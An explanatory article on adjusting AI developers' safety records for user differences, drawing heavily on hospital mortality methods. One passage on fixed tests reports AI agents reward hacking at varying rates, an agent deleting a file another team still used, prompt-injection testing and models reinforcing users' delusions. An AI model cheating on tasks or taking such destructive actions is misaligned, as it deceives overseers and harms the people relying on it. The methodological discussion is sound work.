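# What to adjust for when comparing the safety records of AI developers

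## Why raw safety records mislead, and how adjustment can mislead too

A developer's safety record is the count or rate of harms or failures that people attribute to its product over some period. Two records are hard to compare because AI products serve different people for different purposes. If one assistant comes bundled with office software and another attracts people who are lonely or unwell, the second will probably have the worse record even if the two models behave identically. Statisticians handle this problem by adjustment, which means comparing the products as if some variable, such as the users' health, had the same distribution in both. Most of the methods and nearly all of the vocabulary come from epidemiology and from comparisons between hospitals.

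Adjustment can also mislead, because some differences between two groups of users exist because of what the developers did. Adjusting for these differences hides part of the harm that the comparison was meant to find.

### Counts, rates and fixed tests

The simplest safety record is a count of incidents. The AI Incident Database collects reports of incidents involving AI systems, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies the reports and groups them by alleged developer. Among incidents since 2015 that involve one of the ten most-reported developers, OpenAI accounts for 14% and Meta for 10% (MIT gives no date for these shares). But the developer is unknown for almost half of all reported incidents, and if a modest part of those came from Meta's systems, Meta's share would exceed OpenAI's.

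Severity is hard to judge from an incident report, so weighting incidents by severity may not improve on a bare count. The tracker uses a language model to classify incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a check of the model in which two experts independently reviewed ten incidents. Their agreement on severity of harm was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The figure is rough because the sample is so small, but it gives little reason to trust a fine-grained severity score.

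Even a complete and well-classified count of incidents needs to be divided by the amount of use during which they happened. MIT records a steep rise in incidents associated with OpenAI in 2023, following the public launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. A dangerous product would produce such a rise, but so would an ordinary product that suddenly gained many users and much press attention. Suppose one assistant causes 40 serious harms in a year among 200 million users, and a rival causes 10 among 20 million. The first causes four times as many harms, but its rate is 0.2 per million users and the rival's is 0.5, so the first is 2.5 times safer per user.

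Developers know how much people use their products, so they can publish rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show certain signs of distress, using two denominators.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
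| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(The middle row is not quite like for like. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also takes in implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.)

Even small percentages can represent many people. The technology newsletter Platformer applied the percentage in the first row to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and estimated that 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The rates also depend on the denominator. Signs of attachment are five times as common per user as per message. If the same people began asking ChatGPT for twice as many recipes and spreadsheet formulas, the rate per message would fall even though nobody had become less attached.

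The figures also count signs of psychosis in users' conversations, whether or not the chatbot caused any harm. OpenAI notes that mental distress is present in all human societies, so any large group of users will include some of it. Such a rate therefore partly measures case mix, which is the make-up of a product's users and their needs before the product affects them. A coding assistant and a companion app could respond to psychosis equally well and still have very different shares of users who show signs of it. Dividing by the number of users adjusts for how many people use a product, but not for differences between those people.

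Rates from two companies might also differ because the companies measure differently. OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small changes in measurement can change the result a lot, because a detector sensitive enough to be useful also raises false alarms. If OpenAI's system flags 7 users in 10,000 and a rival's flags the same 7 plus 5 healthy ones, the rival publishes a rate about 70% higher for an identical population.

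Fixed tests avoid the case-mix problem by giving every model the same tasks. In December 2026, the testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of such results that covers 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

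Differences in users cannot explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, since there were no users, and sampling error could not plausibly produce it either. The order among models with similar scores is less certain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, the top of which is close to Gemini 4 Neon's score.

The evaluation group Transluce applied the same idea to conversations about mental health. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants. It used the same user profiles across developers, which Transluce argues allows a controlled comparison that is impossible with real users, because no two of them have the same conversation. The differences were large here too. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations,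 depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for several older ones.

A fixed test doesn't measure how much harm a product does once people use it. Gray Swan chose its 25 scenarios and Transluce designed many of its simulated users to be difficult edge cases, so neither set of results reflects the mix of situations that arise in ordinary use. That mix affects how developers compare because their models have different weaknesses. On Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, Google's newest models were among the strongest, as Faisal noted, although they had trailed OpenAI's on reward hacking. A model's behavior can also depend on the product around it. Transluce could reach the older models only through the developer interface, and it cautioned that they may have behaved differently inside the consumer apps,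 which had their own safeguards.

Anyone who wants to know about harm to actual people therefore has to go back to records of actual use and try to adjust for differences between the users.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

The simplest way to adjust is stratification. The analyst groups users by some variable and compares the products within each group, then averages the results across groups, using the same weights for both products, to get a single adjusted comparison.

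Whether adjusting for a variable helps depends on how the variable relates to the product and to the harm. Epidemiologists draw the possible relationships as arrows, where an arrow from one thing to another means the first influences the second.

A confounder is a variable that influences both which product people use and their risk of harm.

```
product used  <--  distress before first use  -->  harm
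```

People who are already in severe distress when they first use an assistant may prefer one with a warm, chatty manner, and they are also more likely to come to harm whichever assistant they pick. Warm assistants will then have more harm among their users even if they contributed to none of it. Comparing assistants separately among users who were severely distressed at first use and among those who were not removes this distortion.

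A mediator is a variable that the product changes and through which it changes the risk of harm.

```
product used  -->  length of conversation  -->  harm
```

If one assistant keeps people talking for hours, and long conversations are riskier, the assistant causes extra harm by making conversations longer. An analyst who compares long conversations only with other long conversations leaves that harm out of the comparison. This mistake is called over-adjustment. *Not always towards the null*, an epidemiological paper on the subject, uses the same kind of diagram to show that adjusting for a mediator (here, conversation length) gives a biased estimate of the total effect, which is the exposure's whole influence on the outcome by every path. Some writers also use the term for adjusting for colliders, though that error works differently.

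A collider is a variable that two others influence.

```
product used  -->  press report  <--  harm
```

Here the arrows run into the middle variable, called a collider, instead of out of it. Selecting on a collider creates an association that does not exist in the population at large. For example, someone tosses two fair coins out of sight and rings a bell if at least one lands heads. The coins don't influence each other, but looking only at the tosses after which the bell rang creates an association between them. Among those tosses, if the first coin was tails, the second must have been heads, but if the first was heads, the second was heads only half the time.

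*Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference for anthropologists, gives the general result that two independent variables can become associated in at least one stratum of their common effect, or collider. The size and direction of the resulting bias are hard to guess in advance, so the analyst cannot simply correct for it. A database of press reports has the structure drawn above whenever the developer's fame and the severity of the harm both affect what journalists cover.

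### One table, two readings

Two hypothetical assistants, A and B, have 100,000 users each. On both, 1 in 10,000 low-risk users and 20 in 10,000 high-risk users come to harm over a year. The only difference is that 10% of A's users are high-risk, compared with 50% of B's.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low-risk users | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected harms among them, at 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 5 |
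| High-risk users | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected harms among them, at 20 in 10,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Expected harms in all | 29 | 105 |
| Harms per 10,000 users | 2.9 | 10.5 |

In the raw comparison, B looks 3.6 times as harmful as A (105 harms divided by 29). When users are stratified by risk, the ratio is 1.0 in both the low-risk and high-risk groups, so any weighted average is also 1.0. Comparing the number of harms gives the same answer. If both products had the same mix of users as all 200,000 combined, which is 30% high-risk, we would expect each to have 7 harms among 70,000 low-risk users and 60 among 30,000 high-risk users, or 67 in all.

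A short formula shows where the raw gap comes from. If *p* is the share of high-risk users, the number of harms per 10,000 users is

1 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* = 1 + 19*p*.

This comes to 2.9 when *p* is 0.1 and 10.5 when *p* is 0.5. Every other number in the formula is the same for the two products, so the comparison depends only on why *p* differs.

Suppose first that "high-risk" means severe distress before first use, and that people chose their own assistant, with distressed people preferring B. Neither assistant influenced who was distressed beforehand, so the label marks a confounder, and the 76 additional harms among B's users occurred because more distressed people chose it. If the two groups had swapped assistants, the 105 harms would have moved to A with the users. Assuming that prior distress is the only relevant difference between the groups, 1.0 is the right answer, and a newspaper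 that printed 3.6 would wrongly blame B for the effects of its users' prior distress.

The same figures could come from a different situation, in which a researcher randomly assigned 200,000 people to the two assistants, so that the groups were alike at the start, apart from chance. Here "high-risk" means that the assistant drew the person into a long conversation, which A did to 10% of its users and B to 50%. Long conversations could plausibly be more dangerous. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation goes on. In this situation, B drew an extra 40,000 people into the riskier condition, and each faced an added risk of 19 in 10,000, which comes to 76 additional harms. B caused those harms, so the raw ratio of 3.6 is the correct comparison.

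Under the second story, the stratified result of 1.0 still correctly shows that B is no worse than A once a conversation is long. But a person choosing an assistant for a teenager, or a regulator deciding which company to call in, would be badly misled if they read it as "B is no more harmful than A". A fixed test can have the same problem. If the tester sets the number of messages in advance, A and B will score the same, because the design has removed the only difference between them.

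Both stories produce the same table, so no statistical test on the table can distinguish between them. If 29 and 105 were observed counts, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.4 to 5.5 for the raw ratio and from about 0.6 to 1.6 for the stratified ratio. An analyst could therefore rule out luck as the explanation for the raw gap, but the intervals are the same under both stories. Ten times as much data would narrow them around 3.6 and 1.0 but would not help the analyst decide which ratio to report.

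An analyst cannot rely on the textbook conditions for a confounder to decide whether to adjust, either. *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk*, which concerns a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy, gives the usual version. A confounder is an independent risk factor for the outcome, and it is related to the exposure without being affected by it, so it does not lie on the pathway from exposure to outcome. The "high-risk" label in the table easily meets the conditions that an analyst can check by counting, since high-risk users suffer 20 times the harm and are five times as common on B. But the table does not show whether the exposure affects the label. The paper adds that a variable can appear to meet all the conditions and yet be a common effect of the exposure and the outcome (a collider).

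A variable's role can change from one study to the next. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in western Kenya, considers two exposures where the first influences the second and both influence the outcome. For AI assistants, the first exposure is the choice of product and the second is the length of the conversation. A researcher who asks whether long conversations cause harm should adjust for the product, which confounds that relationship by affecting both length and harm. One who asks whether the product causes harm should not adjust for length. A single regression containing both variables gives a coefficient for each, but those coefficients cannot be used to answer both questions.

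Deciding between the two stories requires information that isn't in the table, mainly when the label was recorded and how people came to use one assistant or the other. A questionnaire that someone completes before first using an assistant cannot reflect the assistant's effect on them, but a label that a company assigns after a month of conversations can reflect the person's earlier condition, the assistant's behaviour, or both.

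With a label of the last kind, both the raw ratio of 3.6 and the stratified ratio of 1.0 can be wrong. Suppose 20% of B's users arrived in severe distress and B drew another 30% into long conversations, while A draws nobody in. Both groups have the same risk of 20 in 10,000. If B's users had gone to A instead, only 20% of them would have been high-risk, and the expected number of harms would have been 48 instead of 105. For these people, B is about 2.2 times as harmful as A.

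## What hospital comparisons adjust for, and what they leave out

Hospitals have the same trouble with labels. A patient's record may list kidney failure without a date, so nobody can tell whether the patient arrived with the condition or developed it in the hospital. Because governments publish hospital death rates and sometimes tie payments to them, researchers have had good reason to measure how much such details change the results. The most explicit rules come from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

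### Observed and expected deaths

A risk-adjusted comparison starts with a statistical model that uses characteristics such as age and previous illnesses to predict each patient's chance of dying. The analyst fits the model to patients from many hospitals, so its predictions reflect how similar patients usually fare. The analyst then adds up the predictions for one hospital's patients to get the expected number of deaths, and divides the observed number by it. A ratio above 1 means that more patients died than usually would.

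CMS's *Risk Adjustment* (2017) gives a common formula for turning this ratio back into a rate:

risk-adjusted rate = (observed rate / expected rate) × rate in the reference population

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 heart-attack patients. The model predicts a 5% risk of death for 800 of them and a 30% risk for the other 200, so the expected number of deaths is 40 + 60 = 100, or 10%. If 120 patients die, the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.2. If 8% of heart-attack patients die nationally, the hospital's risk-adjusted rate is 1.2 × 8% = 9.6%. Its raw rate of 12% was 4 points above the national figure, and its sicker patients account for 2.4 of those points.

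The last step assumes that a hospital with 20% more deaths than expected among its own patients would also have 20% more among the nation's patients. This can be wrong, because two hospitals that give identical care can have different ratios of actual to expected deaths. In a hypothetical example, 5% of low-risk patients die at both hospitals, matching the national rate, but 36% of high-risk patients die, compared with 30% nationally. If high-risk patients make up 10% of the first hospital's patients and 50% of the second's, the ratios are 1.08 and 1.17. The second hospital looks worse only because it has a larger share of high-risk patients, for whom both hospitals do worse than the national rate. When quality differs between groups of patients like this, CMS suggests that reporting the groups separately may work better than a single adjusted figure.

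### Risk factors at the start of care

The model should include only differences between patients that the hospital did not cause. CMS's *Risk Adjustment and Risk Stratification in Quality Measurement* (2023) therefore says that risk factors should be present at the start of care, so that analysts don't adjust for the results of bad care by mistake. It gives the example of kidney failure, which a measure of hospital deaths may reasonably adjust for, but not when a patient developed it after admission because the hospital's care was poor.

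Suppose 1,000 patients each arrive with a 10% risk of death, and poor care gives 100 of them kidney failure, which raises their risk to 40%. On average, 90 + 40 = 130 patients will die. A model based on the patients' condition on arrival predicts 100 deaths, so the ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 1.3. But if the model assigns a 40% risk to anyone with kidney failure, whenever it began, it predicts 130 deaths and the ratio is 1.0. Kidney failure is a mediator here, and adjusting for it hides the 30 deaths that the hospital caused. The model should still adjust for kidney failure that patients had on arrival, so a list of permitted diagnoses isn't enough without dates.

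The start of care is less obvious. The 2017 guidance gives "within 24 hours of admission" as an example, but a very ill patient's condition can change a lot in that time.

Many intensive-care units predict deaths with a score called APACHE II, which combines 12 physiological measurements with the patient's diagnosis and long-term health. By convention, staff enter the worst value of each measurement from the first 24 hours. Ho, Dobb and colleagues (2005) examined this window in *A comparison of admission and worst 24-hour Acute Physiology and Chronic Health*. They worried that these values depend partly on treatment, so a high score may reflect poor management instead of a sicker patient.

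The researchers calculated two scores for each of 11,107 admissions to one unit at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia from 1993 to 2003. One score used the values at admission, and the other the worst values in the first 24 hours. They then converted each score into a predicted risk of dying in hospital, using the same published equation.

| | Values at admission | Worst values in 24 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
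| Mean score | 12.7 | 15.4 |
| Predicted mortality | 15.5% | 19.3% |
| Observed mortality | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Observed divided by predicted | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 95% confidence interval for that ratio | 1.00 to 1.10 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 83.8% | 84.6% |

About 1,810 of these patients died. The equation predicted roughly 1,720 deaths from the admission values and 2,140 from the worst values. The unit had 5% more deaths than the first prediction and 16% fewer than the second, although both predictions covered the same patients and the same care.

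Discrimination, in the last row, is the usual measure of how well such a model predicts. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 50%. The two versions had nearly the same discrimination. Both also classified 85.4% of patients correctly when the researchers counted any predicted risk above 50% as a prediction of death. Discrimination depends only on how the model ranks patients. If every patient's predicted risk rose by a quarter, discrimination would stay the same, but the ratio of observed to predicted deaths would fall by a fifth.

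Predictive accuracy therefore gives an analyst almost no basis for choosing between the two versions, and one who relied on it might pick the version that uses the worst values for its extra 0.8 points. But the choice matters a great deal for judging the unit, and it depends on whether treatment could have influenced the measurements, which predictive accuracy doesn't show.

Another common check is calibration, or how closely the predicted risks match the observed death rates. Ho and colleagues found that the admission values were better calibrated, especially among the patients at highest risk, though neither version fitted well. This doesn't settle the matter either, because when the purpose is to judge a hospital, a mismatch between its deaths and the predictions may be what the analyst is looking for. An unusually good unit should have fewer deaths than a sound model predicts.

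The study doesn't show that care in Perth was poor. The worst of several readings can't be better than the first, so the second score would be at least as high as the first score even with perfect care. The published equation was also built for worst values, and using it with admission values will tend to make its predictions too low, so neither 1.05 nor 0.84 is by itself a reliable measure of the unit's care.

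If every unit's score rose by the same proportion, comparisons between units would not change. But scores may rise more where care is worse. For example, two units might have patients with identical admission values and a predicted mortality of 15%. The first treats them promptly, so their worst values imply a risk of 17%, and 15% die. In the second they deteriorate, so their worst values imply 21%, and 18.5% die. The ratios of actual to predicted mortality are 1.00 and 1.23 using admission values, but 0.88 for both units using worst values, which hides the difference in care. Ho and colleagues studied a single unit, so they could not measure how often this happens.

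Moving the measurement to the moment of admission doesn't entirely solve the problem, because many patients have already received treatment by then. *The effect of treatment and clinical course during Emergency Department stay* (2022) followed 1,398 Dutch patients who went from an emergency department to intensive care. Scores from the intensive-care data alone gave a median predicted risk of 10%. When the researchers also counted readings from the emergency department, the median rose to 13%, and the ratio of observed to predicted deaths fell from 0.63 to 0.55. (Some of that rise is again automatic, since they used the most abnormal reading from a longer period.)

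This error runs in the opposite direction to the one with kidney failure. If the emergency department stabilises a patient well, the patient reaches intensive care looking less ill, so the expected number of deaths falls and the hospital's ratio looks worse. The study concludes that the ratios are not directly comparable between hospitals that stabilise patients in different places. An analyst judging the whole hospital should measure a patient's risk at first contact with any part of it. For an AI product, the equivalent is first use, so a risk label from the day the company's safety team first reviewed an account comes too late.

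### Dated and undated diagnoses

Because every hospital has billing records, most hospital comparisons rely on them instead of physiological measurements. These records used to list a patient's diagnoses without showing which ones the patient had on arrival.

*Using Medicare claims data to assess provider quality for CABG surgery* (1997) matched billing records with detailed clinical records for 13,577 patients who had coronary artery bypass surgery (CABG) at all 31 New York hospitals that performed it. The model that used billing records to predict deaths had a discrimination of 0.78, on a scale from 0.5 to 1. Part of that came from complications of surgery that the records listed as earlier illnesses. When the researchers removed them, discrimination fell to 0.71 or 0.73, depending on the version, and assessments of individual hospitals changed considerably.

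So the model had predicted better because its variables included some of the harm. Complications that kill patients predict death very well, so an analyst who keeps whichever variables predict best will tend to keep them. CMS's *Risk Adjustment/Stratification Procedures* warns that an extremely high R², the share of variation in outcomes that a model explains, can be a sign that something is wrong with the model.

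Researchers could measure the effect on hospital rankings in California because the state required hospitals to mark whether each diagnosis was present on admission. *Accuracy of Hospital Report Cards Based on Administrative Data* (Glance, Dick and colleagues, 2006) used 648,866 admissions for seven conditions and operations between 1998 and 2000. For each condition or operation, the study built one model from the diagnoses present on admission and another from all diagnoses.

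For bypass surgery, the undated model missed 40% of the hospitals that the dated model identified as low performers. Of the hospitals that the undated model did identify as low performers, 50% were not low performers in the dated model. The corresponding figures were 33% and 33% for coronary angioplasty, which widens a blocked artery, and 33% and 36% for heart attacks. The dates made little difference for stroke or for repair of an aneurysm in the abdominal aorta.

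Hospitals with many complications avoided poor ratings because a model that treats complications as earlier illnesses makes their patients look sicker on arrival, which raises the number of deaths it expects. Other hospitals probably received poor ratings unfairly because the ratings are relative. A hospital that prevents complications appears to have healthier patients than it really has, so its expected number of deaths falls and an ordinary number of actual deaths may look excessive.

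Missing dates can also distort the outcome being compared, because conditions that patients already had on admission can be counted as complications. Glance, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of date stamping on patient safety measurement in patients undergoing CABG*, looked at eight indicators that US hospitals use to count potentially preventable complications. Among 82,063 Californian bypass patients, the share of supposed complications that were already present on admission ranged from 7% for infections due to medical care to 41% for bedsores. Using the dates reduced the count of bedsores from 228 to 135 and of dangerous blood clots from 512 to 343. It substantially changed hospitals' adjusted rates for three of the eight indicators, including bedsores and clots, and barely changed them for the other five.

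When a diagnosis is undated, an analyst who treats it as a risk factor may give hospitals credit for complications they caused. An analyst who counts it as a complication may blame hospitals that admit sicker patients for illnesses those patients already had.

In 2007 CMS began requiring most hospitals to mark which diagnoses on Medicare claims were present on admission. But many of its own measures still used an older, more cautious rule when researchers tested the present-on-admission codes more than a decade later. That rule left out any diagnosis that appeared only in the record of the current stay and might have been a complication. It excluded most complications, but also many illnesses that patients already had when they arrived. Adding the codes to these measures would therefore allow more adjustment, whereas in California they had allowed less.

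Krumholz, Coppi and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Effectiveness of New Approaches to Improve Mortality Risk Models*, tested the codes on Medicare's measures of death within 30 days, using admissions from 2013 to 2015. Adding them raised discrimination from 0.720 to 0.768 for heart attacks, from 0.685 to 0.694 for heart failure and from 0.715 to 0.735 for pneumonia. The researchers then separated old diagnoses from new ones and replaced broad groups of diagnoses with individual codes, which raised it further to 0.826, 0.776 and 0.804.

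In *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims*, Triche, Xin and colleagues (2021) repeated the first step with admissions from 2015 to 2018 and added three measures of unplanned readmission within 30 days. They also ranked the hospitals, divided them into fifths and counted how many changed position. The last column below leaves out small rural "critical access" hospitals, which did not have to report the codes.

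| Measure | Discrimination without the codes | Discrimination with the codes | Hospitals that moved to a different fifth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deaths: heart attack | 0.728 | 0.774 | 27.0% |
| Deaths: heart failure | 0.684 | 0.694 | 16.8% |
| Deaths: pneumonia | 0.720 | 0.743 | 29.2% |
| Readmissions: heart attack | 0.658 | 0.662 | 9.6% |
| Readmissions: heart failure | 0.611 | 0.611 | 7.3% |
| Readmissions: pneumonia | 0.637 | 0.638 | 9.6% |

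Nearly all of the hospitals that moved went up or down by only one quintile, so the codes did not drastically change the rankings. But discrimination is again a poor guide to how much the rankings changed. For heart-failure readmissions, discrimination did not change at all, but 226 hospitals still moved.

Correct dates raised discrimination by about 0.05 in Medicare's model of heart-attack deaths, because the model gained information about patients as they arrived. In New York's model for bypass patients, correct dates lowered discrimination by 0.05 to 0.07, because they removed information about what had happened to patients after they arrived. Both changes made the hospital comparisons fairer.

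The accuracy of the codes depends on the people who enter them. Triche and colleagues did not check the codes against medical notes, but they cite one earlier study in which the codes were consistent with an independent review for 74.3% of records, and another, from Australia's coding system, that found 93.4% agreement. Each hospital also codes its own patients, which gives it some influence over its expected death rate. Krumholz and colleagues had clinicians remove doubtful entries, such as one for palliative care, from the list of codes that automatically count as present on admission.

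### Deaths after discharge

Outcomes also need to be measured over a set period. CMS asks for a standard one, such as 30 days from admission, because hospitals differ in how long they keep patients. A count of deaths in hospital leaves out deaths after discharge, and the hospital influences when it discharges patients.

Suppose two hospitals have identical patients and give equally good care. At both, 6% of patients die within 5 days, 9% within 12 days and 12% within 30 days. If the first discharges or transfers its surviving patients after 5 days and the second does so after 12, they will report in-hospital death rates of 6% and 9%. The second looks 50% more dangerous, even though 12% of patients die within 30 days at both.

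Drye, Normand and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of hospital risk-standardized mortality rates*, found that the average stay after a heart attack ranged from 2.3 days at one US hospital to 13.7 days at another. They rated hospitals by risk-adjusted deaths in hospital and again by risk-adjusted deaths within 30 days. The choice of measure changed the rating of 8.2% of hospitals for heart attacks, 10.8% for heart failure and 14.7% for pneumonia, and the in-hospital measure favoured hospitals with shorter stays. Adjusting for the patients' condition on arrival does not remove this bias, since both measures already included that adjustment.

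A hospital's in-hospital death rate also depends on where it sends its dying patients. Law, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality*, studied 2.55 million older intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared safety-net hospitals, which treat an unusually high share of poor or underinsured patients, with other hospitals. After adjustment, the odds of dying in hospital were 9% higher at safety-net hospitals (95% confidence interval 6% to 13%). The odds of dying within 30 days were only 1% higher, and the confidence interval included no difference. The other hospitals discharged more patients to hospice care, so more of their patients' deaths happened outside the hospital.

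On the in-hospital measure, 174 of the 666 safety-net hospitals were low performers, compared with 136 on the 30-day measure. Of the original 174, 88 were no longer low performers, but about 50 other safety-net hospitals became low performers. Switching to a fixed window thus lifted a penalty from safety-net hospitals as a group, but it also exposed some whose performance the old measure had overstated.

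A fixed window should be short enough that the care could plausibly have caused the outcome, but a patient may still be treated at two hospitals within it. *Comparing hospital mortality* recommends counting all deaths within 30 days, in or out of hospital, and dividing responsibility for a transferred patient according to the time spent in each place. The same question of how to divide responsibility arises when people switch between AI assistants. A developer that counts harms only among people who still have an account is doing something close to counting only deaths in hospital.

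### The dispute over poverty

People who design hospital measures have argued for years about whether to adjust for patients' poverty, even though it clearly meets the start-of-care rule because it predates admission.

Poverty may raise a patient's risk in ways the hospital can't control. Someone who can't afford medicines or has nobody at home to help may do badly even after excellent treatment. But poor patients may also do badly because hospitals treat them worse, or because the hospitals near them are worse. A model fitted to national data can't separate these causes. It predicts more deaths among poor patients because they die more often nationally, so the expected number includes deaths caused by whatever bad care poor patients usually get.

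Suppose that a quarter of patients are poor, and that nationally 12% of poor patients die and 8% of the others do. Suppose also that half of the 4-point gap comes from the patients' circumstances and half from worse care. A hospital that treats only poor patients, and gives them the care poor patients usually get, has a death rate of 12%. If the model adjusts for poverty, the expected rate is also 12%, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.0, which hides the worse care. If the model ignores poverty, the expected rate is the overall average of 9% and the ratio is 1.33, which counts the effect of the patients' circumstances against the hospital. The right ratio is 1.2, because 10% of these patients would have died with care as good as other patients get. Neither model produces that ratio, and with real data nobody knows how much of the gap comes from worse care.

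In *Developing and Testing Risk Adjustment Models for Social and Functional Status-Related Risk* (2021), the National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of healthcare quality, gives arguments for and against adjusting for patients' social disadvantage. Without adjustment, hospitals that serve poor people may suffer unfair financial penalties, and others may avoid such patients to protect their scores, which would make inequality worse. But adjusted scores may conceal unequal care and in effect set a lower standard for disadvantaged patients.

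The Forum has changed its position on adjusting for social risk factors. Before 2014 it prohibited this in the measures it reviewed, because it feared that adjustment would mask inequity. A panel it convened in 2014 recommended allowing adjustment where there was both a conceptual reason and an empirical relationship to support it, and in 2015 the Forum lifted the ban for a trial period. Its 2021 draft guidance describes how to build the adjustment and also instructs developers of measures to report results separately by social group.

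Downing, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Racial and Socioeconomic Disparities With Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized*, compared Medicare patients from poorer and richer neighbourhoods within the same hospital. The patients had heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia, and the comparison adjusted for age, sex and illness. Readmission rates were 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher for the poorer group, depending on the condition, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Death rates were about equal for heart attacks and pneumonia, and 1.1 points lower in the poorer group for heart failure. The gaps in readmission by race were larger, with rates for Black patients 2.8 to 4.3 points higher than for white patients at the same hospital.

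Hospitals that did well for one group also tended to do well for the other. The researchers found no evidence that particular hospitals were responsible for the disparities, and suggested a systemic cause. That weakens the idea that a few bad hospitals produce the gap, but a systemic cause could be either hardship outside hospital or worse treatment in nearly every hospital, so the result is compatible with both sides' positions. The study also included only hospitals with at least 25 patients from each income group, and only 16% to 26% of hospitals qualified. This excluded hospitals that serve almost only poor patients, where the dispute matters most.

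CMS's rule is to adjust for a patient characteristic that affects the outcome if it is independent of the quality of care, and to stratify by it if it is correlated with quality. "Independent" here means that a hospital treats patients with and without the characteristic in exactly the same way and those who have it still do worse. CMS uses "stratify" more narrowly than statisticians often do, to mean publishing a separate result for each group without averaging them into one adjusted score. In the example, readers would see death rates of 12% for poor patients and 8% for the rest. They could compare hospitals on their treatment of poor patients and still see the national gap.

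CMS also reproduces 2020 advice from the US health department's planning and evaluation office. The office recommended against adjusting measures of outcomes such as deaths and readmissions for social risk, in either public reporting or payment. It recommended adjusting surveys of patients' experience for both purposes, and measures of resource use only for payment.

Publishing separate results is more honest when nobody knows why a group does worse, though it doesn't reveal the reason. Applying the rule also requires knowing whether a factor is correlated with quality, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. Later work tries to split the differences between hospitals into separate causal paths. The rule works only for factors that have passed the start-of-care test. Kidney failure that a hospital causes is certainly correlated with quality, but publishing separate death rates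 for patients with and without it would still hide the hospital's role in causing it.

Age could raise the same problem in comparisons of AI assistants that poverty raises in comparisons of hospitals. A user's age is fixed before first use, and teenagers may be at higher risk whichever assistant they choose. But if most assistants also handle teenagers badly, adjusting for age would build that bad handling into the expected rate, and an assistant as bad as the others would score 1.0. Reporting a separate figure for teenagers would let parents and regulators see the problem.

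## Deciding which question the comparison answers

The dispute over adjusting for poverty persists partly because people use the same rate to answer different questions. An official who sets a hospital's payments wants to know how well the staff did with the patients they had, while a poor patient choosing between hospitals wants to know where they are more likely to survive. One adjusted rate can't answer both questions, so an analyst has to choose one before deciding what to adjust for.

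### Total and direct effects

Statisticians define such questions by asking what would happen to the same people under different conditions. Let Y be a person's outcome over a year, with 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. Y(a) is the outcome that person would have after using assistant A, and Y(b) is the outcome after using assistant B. E[ ] means the average over a stated group of people, so E[Y(a)] is the share of the group who would come to harm if they all used A. The total effect of using B instead of A is

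E[Y(b)] − E[Y(a)].

Nobody can observe both Y(a) and Y(b) for the same person over the same year. The analyst has to estimate the missing outcome from other people, so differences between users can bias the comparison. The result also depends on which group is studied, because B might be riskier than A for teenagers but no riskier for adults.

The direct effect needs another symbol. Let M be a mediator, such as how heavily a person uses the assistant, and let m be one particular value of it, such as two hours a day. Y(b, m) is the outcome the person would have if they used B and something fixed M at m. The direct effect is

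E[Y(b, m)] − E[Y(a, m)].

Each value of m has its own direct effect. Suppose light use carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 on both assistants, while heavy use carries a risk of 20 in 10,000 on A and 30 in 10,000 on B. The direct effect is 0 at light use and 10 in 10,000 at heavy use. If A turns 10% of people into heavy users and B turns 50% into heavy users, the harm rates are 2.9 and 15.5 in 10,000, so the total effect is 12.6 in 10,000. Most of that gap would remain even if heavy use were no riskier on B than on A.

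An analyst who adjusts for a mediator, such as how heavily people use an assistant, no longer estimates the total effect and can at best estimate a direct effect. Estimating the direct effect requires that the two assistants' users be comparable, apart from differences the analyst has measured, and that light and heavy users of the same assistant be comparable in the same way. Randomly assigning people to assistants meets the first requirement but not the second, because people still choose how heavily to use the assistant they are given.

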